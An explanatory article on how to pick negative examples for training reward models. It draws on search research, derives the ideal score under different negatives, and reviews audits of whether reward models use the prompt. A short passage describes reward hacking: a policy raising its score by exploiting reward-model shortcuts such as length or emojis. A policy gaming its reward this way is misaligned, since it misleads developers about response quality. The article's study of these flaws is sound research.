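# Choosing negative examples for reward models: what retrieval research on random, in-batch and hard negatives implies

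## What is a negative example, in search and in reward modelling?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how highly people would rate that response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft answers. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and the worse one is the negative example. Usually both responses answer the same prompt, but a developer can also use a response to some other prompt as the worse one. This requires no new data, since any dataset of prompts and responses contains many possible mismatches.

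Search engines have relied on mismatches of this kind for years. The models that match queries to documents learn from a relevant document and a set of irrelevant ones, and researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, have studied extensively how to choose the irrelevant ones. How much of what they learned applies to reward models depends on how similar the two training problems are.

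### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The traditional way to get pairs is to ask people. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which labellers see a prompt and two responses and say which they prefer, sometimes grading how strongly. Each judgement yields a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Labellers can also rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs.

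Language models now do much of the labelling, and some developers skip the comparison. Lambert reports that in the preference data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen response is simply the output of a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected response that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an account of how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined public pairs with their own, for a total of 82,000. One of the public datasets has grades from −3 to 3, and they discarded pairs graded zero, where the two responses were about equally good.

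A rejected response has lost a comparison, but it is not necessarily bad. People often disagree about such comparisons, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for several older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because the labellers did not agree with each other.

To turn pairs into a training signal, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₊ for the chosen response, y₋ for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers y₊:

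P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17, so training would adjust the scores more strongly.

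The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt (a prompt offset) therefore doesn't change the training loss, and ordinary pairs cannot fix the overall level of the scores for that prompt.

The reward model is normally an existing language model with a small extra layer. It takes the prompt and response together as one text, and the extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of that text into a single number. Wang and colleagues started from a model with 72 billion parameters and trained it on their pairs for one pass, because they had found that longer training did not help.

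A model of this kind is pointwise, meaning it scores one response at a time, without the other as input. The main alternative is a pairwise ranking model, which receives the prompt and both responses in one text, labelled A and B, and outputs the probability that A is better. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, used a pairwise model and randomly swapped the order of the responses so that position would carry no information. Language models prompted to act as judges are often pairwise too.

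Pairwise models are more flexible. A pairwise model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no three scores can reproduce. But it gives no score to a single response, so picking the best of many takes a series of comparisons. The distinction also matters when the negative is a response to another prompt. A pairwise model can directly compare how well two responses fit the prompt, while a pointwise model has to reflect a poor fit in the score it gives one response alone. A result for one kind therefore may not hold for the other. Here, "reward model" without qualification means the pointwise kind.

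### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N selection. A policy, meaning the language model whose responses the reward model scores, writes N responses to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

selected response = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective, as Liu and colleagues state it, is to maximise the average of

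r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty. They sampled a group of responses to each prompt, subtracted the group's mean score from each response's score, and divided by the group's standard deviation. A prompt offset cancels in that subtraction, just as it does in best-of-N.

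A constant added to every score for one prompt does not cancel when a developer compares scores across prompts. Lambert gives an example of selecting good responses for further training, with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt gives one per prompt, while taking the five highest scores overall gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. If 0.5 were added to every score for the fifth prompt, the Bradley–Terry loss on ordinary pairs would not change, but that prompt would take at least three of the five places.

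Each of these uses favours responses that the reward model overrates. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model rather than by giving better responses. Length is a familiar example. Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (words or pieces of words), and a policy trained on its scores will learn to ramble. Length is a shortcut, a feature that separates better examples from worse ones in training but isn't what the label should measure. Bold type, emojis and stock opening phrases can also be shortcuts. None of them requires attention to the prompt, and both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a reward model can learn them while largely ignoring what the user asked. This is the main argument for adding responses from other prompts.

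### How search models learn

A search system must find the few passages in a large collection that are relevant to a query. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) searched 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Running a large neural network over all of them for every question would take far too long, so they used a dual encoder. One network turns the question into a vector (a list of 768 numbers), another turns each passage into a vector of the same length, and the passage's score is the dot product of the two. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes them once and stores them.

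A cross-encoder takes the query and passage as one text. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), an early example, a single network returns the probability that the passage is relevant. Every word of the query can interact with every word of the passage, which improves the network's judgements. But the network must run separately for each candidate, so cross-encoders usually rerank a shortlist of perhaps a thousand passages from a faster method. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) treats the cross-encoder as the upper bound on retrieval quality, but far too slow for the first pass.

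Both designs need negatives. For their dual encoder, Karpukhin and colleagues used the contrastive loss, also called the softmax loss, over one relevant passage with score s₀ and n irrelevant ones with scores s₁ to sₙ:

loss = −log [ exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the relevant passage out of the whole set. With a single negative, it equals σ(s₀ − s₁), and the contrastive loss becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. In the earlier example, a positive at 1.2 and one negative at 0.4 give a probability of 0.69. Adding two negatives at −1 and −2 lowers the probability to 0.62 and raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.47. Most of the remaining probability still goes to the negative at 0.4.

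Some reward models also learn from more than two responses to a prompt. Lambert describes a version, used for the Starling models, in which labellers rank K responses and the loss multiplies a series of such fractions. The first compares the best response with all the others, the second compares the second best with those that remain, and so on. The first fraction has the same form as the contrastive loss, with the other K − 1 responses to the same prompt as negatives.

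The two fields differ more in where the negatives come from. Search datasets typically label only relevant passages. Most queries in MS MARCO, a widely used collection of queries with passages from the Web, have a single labelled passage, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, note that the true number of relevant ones is probably higher. Karpukhin and colleagues treated everything without a label as irrelevant by default and compared three sources of negatives:

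- random passages from the collection;
- passages that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer, found with BM25, a classic keyword-matching formula;
- passages that are the right answer to other questions in the training data.

An in-batch negative is a passage that is the positive for another question in the same training batch (the group of examples that the model processes in one step). With 128 questions in a batch, each question has its own passage as the positive and the other 127 as negatives. A dual encoder needs little extra computation to use these negatives, because it can get all 16,384 scores from 128 question vectors and 128 passage vectors. A cross-encoder would need a separate run for each score. Reward models are built like cross-encoders, so a developer who wants many negatives per prompt has to run the model separately on each one.

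| Search | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Passage | Response |
| Passage labelled relevant | Preferred response |
| Unjudged passage, assumed irrelevant | Off-prompt response, assumed worse |
| Passage with the query's words but no answer | Near-prompt negative |
| Passage judged and graded lower (rare) | On-prompt rejected response (the usual case) |
| Cross-encoder used as reranker | Reward model |

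The analogy is weakest in the row about graded passages. A reward model's usual negative is a response that somebody read and liked less than another good attempt at the same task. Search researchers seldom have such negatives, and much of their work on negatives tries to find the difficult examples that reward-model developers already get from their labellers. Ordinary preference pairs lack easy negatives, meaning responses that don't address the prompt at all.

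### One prompt, five negatives

For example, the prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft?" and the preferred response "About six minutes once the water is boiling, then cool it under the tap." A developer could pair this response with any of the following as the negative example.

- An on-prompt rejected response: "That depends on taste. Keep an eye on the pan." It addresses the question and lost the comparison because it is no help.
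- A random off-prompt response: "The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648." The statement is true and has nothing to do with eggs.
- A near-prompt negative: "About eleven minutes once the water is boiling, then cool it under the tap." Someone wrote this for a question about hard-boiled eggs, where it is a good answer.
- A deliberately degraded response: "About six minutes once the water is boiling, then leave it in the hot water for ten more." This is the preferred response with an error put in on purpose.
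- A false negative: "Six and a half minutes in boiling water, then an ice bath." Its author was answering a question about eggs for ramen. Paired automatically with the present prompt it would count as the worse response, though it is at least as good.

The random response differs from the preferred one in almost every respect, so a model can tell them apart by topic alone. The near-prompt negative shares the preferred response's topic, wording and style, and only the number of minutes is wrong for this prompt. What a model learns from each kind of negative depends largely on how much the negative has in common with the preferred response. A hard negative is any negative that the current model, or a similar one, has difficulty distinguishing from a positive, so a hard negative can become an easy one as the model improves.

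Developers and benchmark builders already use most of these. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to be slightly off topic, and used the answers to the rewritten prompts as rejected responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in building a test set, *RewardBench 2*. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, and the three wrong responses discuss its effects on diplomacy, on the environment and on American public opinion. For another part of the test, they instructed models to insert subtle factual errors into their answers, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" in an answer about cricket. They also included prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A dataset that marked "green" as worse than "red" for that prompt would contain a false negative.

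### Three benchmarks

Most of the experiments on negatives report their results on one or more of these tests:

- RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores a verified better response above a worse one to the same prompt, with 50% as the result of guessing.
- RewardBench 2 measures, mainly, how often a reward model picks the one right response out of four, across six domains, with 25% as the result of guessing.
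- AlpacaEval 2 measures a policy: the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the policy's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 instructions.

The AlpacaEval judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Their length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both responses had the same length, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

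Reward-model benchmark scores also do not always predict how well policies perform. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poorly aligned policies, but that the highest-scoring model did not necessarily produce the best policy.

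## Do reward models take the prompt into account?

The argument for using responses to other prompts as negatives is that a reward model trained on ordinary pairs might score responses without regard to the prompt. Researchers have tested this by removing the prompt, or replacing it with another, and comparing the scores. Most of the reward models they tested give a response a much lower score under the wrong prompt, so the prompt does affect the score. But which of two responses wins depends on the difference between their scores, and in at least one strong model that difference stayed about the same when both responses got the wrong prompt.

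### Why the loss can fall if the prompt has no effect

Suppose a reward model's score depends on the response alone, so that r(x, y) = g(y). The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair becomes

loss = −log σ(g(y₊) − g(y₋))

A reward model can lower its training loss even if its scores don't depend on the prompt. If each response occurs in only one pair, a flexible enough model can bring the loss close to zero by giving every chosen response a high score and every rejected response a low one. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that real datasets are close to this case because there are vastly more possible responses than training examples, so two examples rarely contain the same pair of responses.

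A reward model has to use the prompt only when the data contain conflicts, meaning pairs of responses whose ranking depends on the prompt. Suppose the egg answer from the earlier example beats the sentence about the Peace of Westphalia when the question is about eggs, and loses to it when the question is about the Thirty Years' War. A model that scores responses alone must give the same gap (the difference between the two scores) both times. Its best option is a gap of zero, which gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 on each example, no better than guessing. Ordinary preference data contain hardly any conflicts, and off-prompt negatives are an easy way to create them.

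This argument shows only that the loss permits a model to ignore the prompt. A reward model computes its score from an internal state that already depends on the prompt, so training may well produce a score that uses the prompt even if the loss doesn't require it.

### Swapping the prompt and comparing the gap

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly released reward model. They took preference pairs from two of the datasets it was trained on and computed the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses, then recomputed it after replacing the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The new gaps were centred on the original values. In the egg example, this would mean that "About six minutes" beats "That depends on taste" by roughly the same amount even if the user had asked about the Thirty Years' War.

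It is unclear how serious this problem is. Mao and colleagues regard the mismatched comparisons as meaningful queries that the model gets wrong, but nobody has collected human judgements on them. A clear and accurate response may deserve a higher score than a sloppy one even when neither answers the question. The pairs also came from the model's training data, so the model could have memorised which response won. A memorised score gap might be more likely to persist when the prompt changes than a gap on a new pair.

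### Splitting the gap into two parts

To measure how much of a gap is independent of the prompt, Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₁ is the prompt-related component and r₂ the prompt-free one, so the reward gap between two responses is Δr₁ + Δr₂. The equation alone doesn't determine r₁ and r₂, because any function of the response could move from one term to the other.

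An obvious choice for r₂ would be the response's average score over many prompts. Their counterexample has two responses, A and B. For one prompt in a thousand, A scores a million and B scores 0. For all the others, A scores 0 and B scores 1. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B wins for 99.9% of prompts. A few extreme scores can dominate an average of scores, so they average probabilities of winning, which always lie between 0 and 1. The prompt-free gap is the number Δr₂ for which

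average over prompts of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂) = 1/2

In other words, they subtract the same number, the prompt-free gap, from the gap under every prompt, and choose it so that what remains favours neither response on average. If the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, and the two prompts count equally, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. In the counterexample, the prompt-free gap is about 1 in B's favour. The left side of the equation falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search can find Δr₂ without training a second model.

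Mao and colleagues derive the condition from information theory, treating the preference implied by each component as a random label. They require that the prompt-related label carry no information about which response the model favours on average over prompts, and that the prompt-free label carry information only about that average preference. Many useless splits meet both requirements, including one in which the prompt-related gap is infinite for every pair, so they also require the prompt-related label to be as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. They prove that a split meeting the one-half condition is optimal.

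The average covers prompts that could plausibly have led to the two responses. If a developer has the language model that wrote the responses, they can compute the weights from its token probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the actual prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly sampled prompts.

The prompt-free gap depends heavily on the choice of p. If a reward model has a gap of 3 under the actual prompt and 0 under every other prompt, it is about as prompt-dependent as a model can be. Yet the formula gives it a prompt-free gap of 1.5 when p = 0.5, about 0.2 when p = 0.1, and the full 3 when p = 1. The prompt-free gap is therefore better suited to comparing pairs within one dataset than to measuring how far a reward model neglects prompts. Mao and colleagues also note that real scores may not split into a sum at all, and for that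 reason they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

What they do use the split for is choosing training examples. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Sample preference pairs and compute each pair's prompt-free gap, chosen minus rejected.
2. Put a pair in the next training batch if its gap is below a threshold. Otherwise return it to the pool, up to a limited number of times.
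3. Update the reward model on the batch with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Divide the sampled gaps into a low and a high cluster, and move the threshold towards the boundary between them.

A negative prompt-free gap means that the rejected response scores higher when the prompt is disregarded. For example, if a model has learned to favour length, the gap would be negative for a pair in which a short correct answer beat a long, rambling one. Training on such a pair either weakens the shortcut or strengthens the prompt's influence. The model learns less from a pair with a large positive gap, because the shortcut already gives the right answer. Like hard-negative mining in search, the method favours examples that the current model gets wrong. It uses the other prompts only to measure the gap, and every training pair is still an ordinary on-prompt pair.

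Mao and colleagues first tried this with a one-billion-parameter reward model on two artificial datasets drawn from SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. In the first, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for those pairs and shrank for the other 20%, as one would expect if the model was learning to reward length. Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps kept the gaps similar in the two groups, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. The largest gains were in chat (78.0% to 86.8%) and safety (36.4% to 45.1%).

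For the second dataset, they took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the preference reversed and an extra instruction at the end of the prompt. If the longer response had originally won, the instruction asked for a response "as short as possible"; otherwise, it asked for one as long as possible. A model cannot resolve these conflicts without the prompt. Yet ordinary training on this mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, against 52.0% for the original pairs alone. The prompt-free component also came to favour the responses that had originally lost. Their selection method raised the score to 51.6%, so even with selection, the reversed pairs did not make the reward model better at general comparisons. Because the added instructions were all about length, they may have taught the model more about length than about reading prompts.

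The main experiments used ordinary data and larger models. The comparison included Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, which adds off-prompt responses as negatives.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 4 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 38.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
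| AlpacaEval 2, DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. In the last row, the reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to each prompt, and the policy then trained on those pairs with DPO, which learns directly from preferences. The 1.1-point difference from RRM in that row is about as large as the variation between runs, but the other gains are larger.

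Mao and colleagues suggest that their method does better than RRM because mismatched pairs disturb the preferences that the model learns from real pairs. This is a conjecture, since the two methods also differ in other ways. The results do show that a developer can use other prompts to improve a reward model without training it on mismatched pairs. They are weaker evidence that the improvement came from the prompt having more influence on the reward, because RewardBench and AlpacaEval don't measure that influence directly.

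### Removing the question from a maths problem

A more drastic test is to delete the prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models for mathematics, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect rather than from preferences. They measured how much each score changed when they removed the question or parts of the solution, paired the solution with another question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

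Removing the question changed the scores least and also kept the ranking of solutions to the same question closest to the original. Pairing a solution with the wrong question changed the scores more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Leaving out the question had little effect on best-of-N selection. A 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks by itself. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, the average was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. With four solutions to choose from, the average fell slightly more, from 66.2% to 65.3%.

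Xu and colleagues conclude that these models judge whether a text is consistent more than whether it solves the problem. The results fit that reading, since removing the question creates no contradiction, while changing its numbers makes it contradict the solution. But a worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the question, so deleting the question leaves much of its information in place. The candidates also came from a capable maths model answering the right question, and their mistakes were probably mostly in the working. A reward model can find an arithmetic error without seeing the question, but it would need the prompt to tell that an essay breaks the user's word limit, because nothing in the essay reveals the limit.

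### Swapping the prompt and comparing the score

The broadest test so far is an audit by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) in *Poolwise*, a paper mainly about selecting responses across prompts. They scored each of 1,038 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations with human ratings, under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same set. The wrong-prompt margin is the average fall in score under the random prompts, measured in standard deviations of the scores under the responses' own prompts.

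For six reward models with seven or eight billion parameters, the margin was between 1.1 and 3.7. Between 88 and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Rewording the prompt without changing the task moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so the lower scores with wrong prompts are not just due to unfamiliar wording.

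| Reward model | Own prompt beats all four | Random prompt | Most similar wording | Related task | Sub-question | Random prompt, no end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 99% | 3.16 | 3.09 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 98% | 3.60 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 2.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 88% | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM | 99% | 3.65 | 3.24 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
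| URM | 99% | 3.25 | 3.11 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.28 |
| DPA (Mistral) | 94% | 3.37 | 2.94 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 3.37 |

All columns after the first show margins. Prompts of about the same length as the original gave almost the same margins as random ones, so prompt length is not the explanation. Choosing the four prompts with the most similar wording also made little difference, but the set has only 519 prompts, and even the closest may be about something else.

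Prompts written to be close to the original had a much larger effect. For the related-task column, a language model wrote three prompts per original that asked for something else on a related subject. Margins fell by a third to a half in most models, but hardly at all in Tulu 3, whose margin was already small. When the substitute asked only part of the original question, margins were 0.7 to 1.3, and only 69 to 79% of responses scored higher under the original prompt. Small margins are partly appropriate here, because a response that answers a whole question usually answers part of it too, so its score shouldn't necessarily fall far under the narrower prompt.

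Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also checked whether some prompts get higher scores regardless of the response. When they put the same stock reply ("Thank you for your question...") under every prompt, the original prompt scored higher than the random ones no more often than chance. The margins for random prompts therefore come from the match between prompt and response. But two models, Skywork (Llama 3.1) and DPA, scored the original prompt above prompts for related tasks more often than chance even with the stock reply, so part of their margins for related tasks reflects the prompts themselves.

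The last column shows that input formatting can change the results of such tests. Chat models expect a special marker at the end of each message, and most reward models compute the score at that marker. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, URM's margin dropped from 3.25 to 0.28 and ArmoRM's from 3.64 to 0.68. DPA's margin did not change because its format has no such marker. A developer who repeats the test with wrongly formatted input could easily conclude that a reward model ignores prompts when it doesn't.

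These results did not depend on off-prompt negatives. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry loss. The average margins were 1.9 and 2.0, and 91% and 95% of responses scored higher with the right prompt than with any of four random ones. Training the same models to predict the ratings themselves gave larger margins (2.5 and 2.75). So although a model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss without using the prompt, in practice it still learns to give mismatched responses lower scores.

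### How both findings can be true

A wrong prompt can lower two scores by the same amount. Suppose the chosen response scores 4 and the rejected one 2, and under a wrong prompt they score 1 and −1. Each score has fallen by 3, a large wrong-prompt margin, and the gap is still 2. In general,

fall in gap = fall in y₁'s score − fall in y₂'s score

so the gap changes only if the wrong prompt hurts one response more than the other. Mao and colleagues measured the gap, in which any shared fall cancels. The margins in *Poolwise* measure the fall. A reward model could have a margin of three standard deviations and still rank every pair of responses without regard to the prompt.

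The *Poolwise* audit also has some evidence on gaps, though it did not include QRM-Llama3-8B. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how strongly score differences between responses to the same prompt follow differences in human helpfulness ratings. The figures below are for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated responses per prompt. They show how many standard deviations the score rises when the rating rises by one standard deviation. The generic prompt is one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond."

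| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic prompt | Random wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA (Mistral) | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Changing the prompt weakened the relation between helpfulness and score by at least half in every model, as the first and last columns show. In three models the relation reversed, so that less helpful responses tended to score higher, perhaps because a vague answer fits a wrong prompt less badly than a detailed one does. On HelpSteer2 the relation stayed positive, but it also fell by more than half in every model except Tulu 3.

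These results make it unlikely that most reward models ignore the prompt when ranking responses. They don't refute Mao and colleagues, who tested another model. A gap can also persist for reasons unrelated to helpfulness, such as length, and a comparison with ratings would not detect it. Memorisation may also play some part, since ArmoRM and DPA kept the strongest positive relation under wrong prompts and the documented training data for both includes HelpSteer. The generic-prompt column suggests that the maths result does not extend to general chat, where removing the user's request eliminated most of the agreement with human ratings.

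Greater sensitivity to the prompt does not always make a reward model better. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, changed only the demographic words in prompts where those words made no difference to the right answer. A Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described the person as white or male. The increase was greater for responses that the policy had written for those prompts. An equal increase for all responses to a prompt is a prompt offset, which cancels in reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt. A change in which response scores highest would not cancel, and could teach the policy to answer the demographic groups differently.

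### Which test matters for which use

Best-of-N selection and group-based reinforcement learning compare responses that a policy wrote for the same prompt. Nearly all of these will be on topic, so a developer needs to know whether the score gap between two reasonable responses depends on the details of the prompt. The tests of gaps and rankings provide evidence about this, but a large wrong-prompt margin provides little. The margin matters if some responses drift off topic, because the reward model then has to score them below the others.

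That last comparison changes the response to a fixed prompt, while the *Poolwise* audit changes the prompt and keeps the response. The two can differ for a single pair, because changing the prompt also changes the prompt offset. But they are equal when averaged over every possible mismatch in a dataset with one response per prompt, because both subtract the mean score of the mismatched pairs from that of the matched pairs. A margin of three standard deviations therefore suggests that a reward model already scores most random off-prompt responses well below proper answers.

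When filtering a dataset across prompts, the level of the score matters as well as the margin. A large margin helps to catch responses that a data error has attached to the wrong prompt, but a score of 2 may still mean different quality for two different prompts, because their prompt offsets may differ.

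## What does a model learn from each kind of negative, in theory?

The prompt offset and what a model can learn from each kind of negative both follow from the mathematics of the training loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a response's score depends on how often it appears as the better example for a prompt and how often it appears as the worse one. Changing the negatives changes only the second frequency, but this can reverse the ranking of two responses.

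### Deriving the ideal score

For a prompt x, let p₊(y|x) be the probability that a positive (the better example) is the response y, and p₋(y|x) the probability that a negative is y. Suppose someone draws one response of each kind independently, shuffles them and labels them a and b. Either a is the positive and b the negative, or the reverse, so

P(a is the positive) = p₊(a|x)·p₋(b|x) / [p₊(a|x)·p₋(b|x) + p₊(b|x)·p₋(a|x)]

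Write w(y) for the ratio p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x). Dividing the top and bottom by p₋(a|x)·p₋(b|x) gives

P(a is the positive) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)) = σ(log w(a) − log w(b))

The reward model's estimate of this probability is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), and the average Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the estimate is correct for every pair. The score differences must then equal the differences in log w, which means that

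r(x, y) = log p₊(y|x) − log p₋(y|x) + c(x)

Here c(x), the prompt offset, can be any amount that is the same for all responses to x. Comparisons don't determine it because each one takes place within a single prompt. Negatives written for another prompt don't determine it either, because the model still scores both responses under x.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived the same ratio for the contrastive loss, with one positive among any number of negatives. The number of negatives does not affect the ideal score. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that a loss of this form converges to the right answer even with one negative per positive, if the model can represent that answer. Their version also corrects each score for the probability of drawing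 that response as a negative, so that the choice of negatives has no effect on the final result. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models has no such correction, and the choice of negatives stays in the score.

The assumption that positives and negatives are drawn independently fails for real preference pairs, because a labeller compares the two responses. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) covers this case. If labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some set of hidden scores, training recovers those scores, plus an offset for each prompt. When one policy wrote both responses, the scores rank responses in the same order as the ratio w, since a response with a higher score wins more often and so appears more often among the positives.

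*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores fits the labellers' choices, for instance because their preferences are circular, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores depend on which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

### On-prompt rejected responses: quality within a prompt

Suppose that one policy writes both responses in each pair, and that a response y wins a share v of its comparisons. Its probability as a positive is proportional to how often the policy writes it times v, and its probability as a negative is proportional to the same frequency times 1 − v. The frequency cancels:

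log p₊(y|x) − log p₋(y|x) = log [v / (1 − v)]

A response that wins 90% of its comparisons has a log ratio of log 9 ≈ 2.2, however often the policy produces it. A model trained with on-prompt negatives therefore learns how good a response is compared with other responses to the same prompt.

The cancellation fails when different models write the chosen and rejected responses, as a large and a small model did for the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data. The ideal score is then the log probability of the response under the large model minus its log probability under the small one. *Dr. SoW* (2024) uses this kind of difference as a reward, without training a reward model. This reward did well on RewardBench only when the stronger model was much better aligned with human preferences than the weaker one. A response scores higher for anything more typical of the stronger model, including harmless habits of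 phrasing, so the score measures quality only to the extent that the stronger model's habits are improvements.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, turned this into a training method. They first trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss to recognise whether two responses to a prompt came from the same policy, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. Their 7-billion-parameter model matched preference labels on 81.0% of science and maths comparisons, against 54.8% for the best earlier reward models they tested. It also compares each response with a reference answer, which may explain part of the gain.

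### Off-prompt responses: how specific a response is to its prompt

Now suppose that every negative is a chosen response to a randomly drawn prompt. Its distribution no longer depends on x, so p₋(y|x) becomes p₊(y), the average of p₊(y|x′) over all prompts x′. The ideal score is

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₊(y)] + c(x)

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the prompt and the response. It is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for a response that is 1,000 times as likely under this prompt as on average, and zero for one that is equally likely under every prompt. If the positives are typical responses rather than preferred ones, the PMI involves no judgement of quality.

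Even with preferred responses as positives, it contains surprisingly little about quality. Take a response that nobody would write for any prompt but x. Its average probability p₊(y) is then p₊(y|x) multiplied by the frequency of x among the prompts, and its PMI is

log [p₊(y|x) / (frequency of x · p₊(y|x))] = log [1 / frequency of x]

The response's own probability cancels, so every response that occurs only under x gets the same score, whether it wins nearly all its comparisons or very few. In the egg example, a model trained only on random off-prompt negatives would learn that both "About six minutes" and a clumsy answer about soft yolks belong to the question, but it would not learn to score the better one higher.

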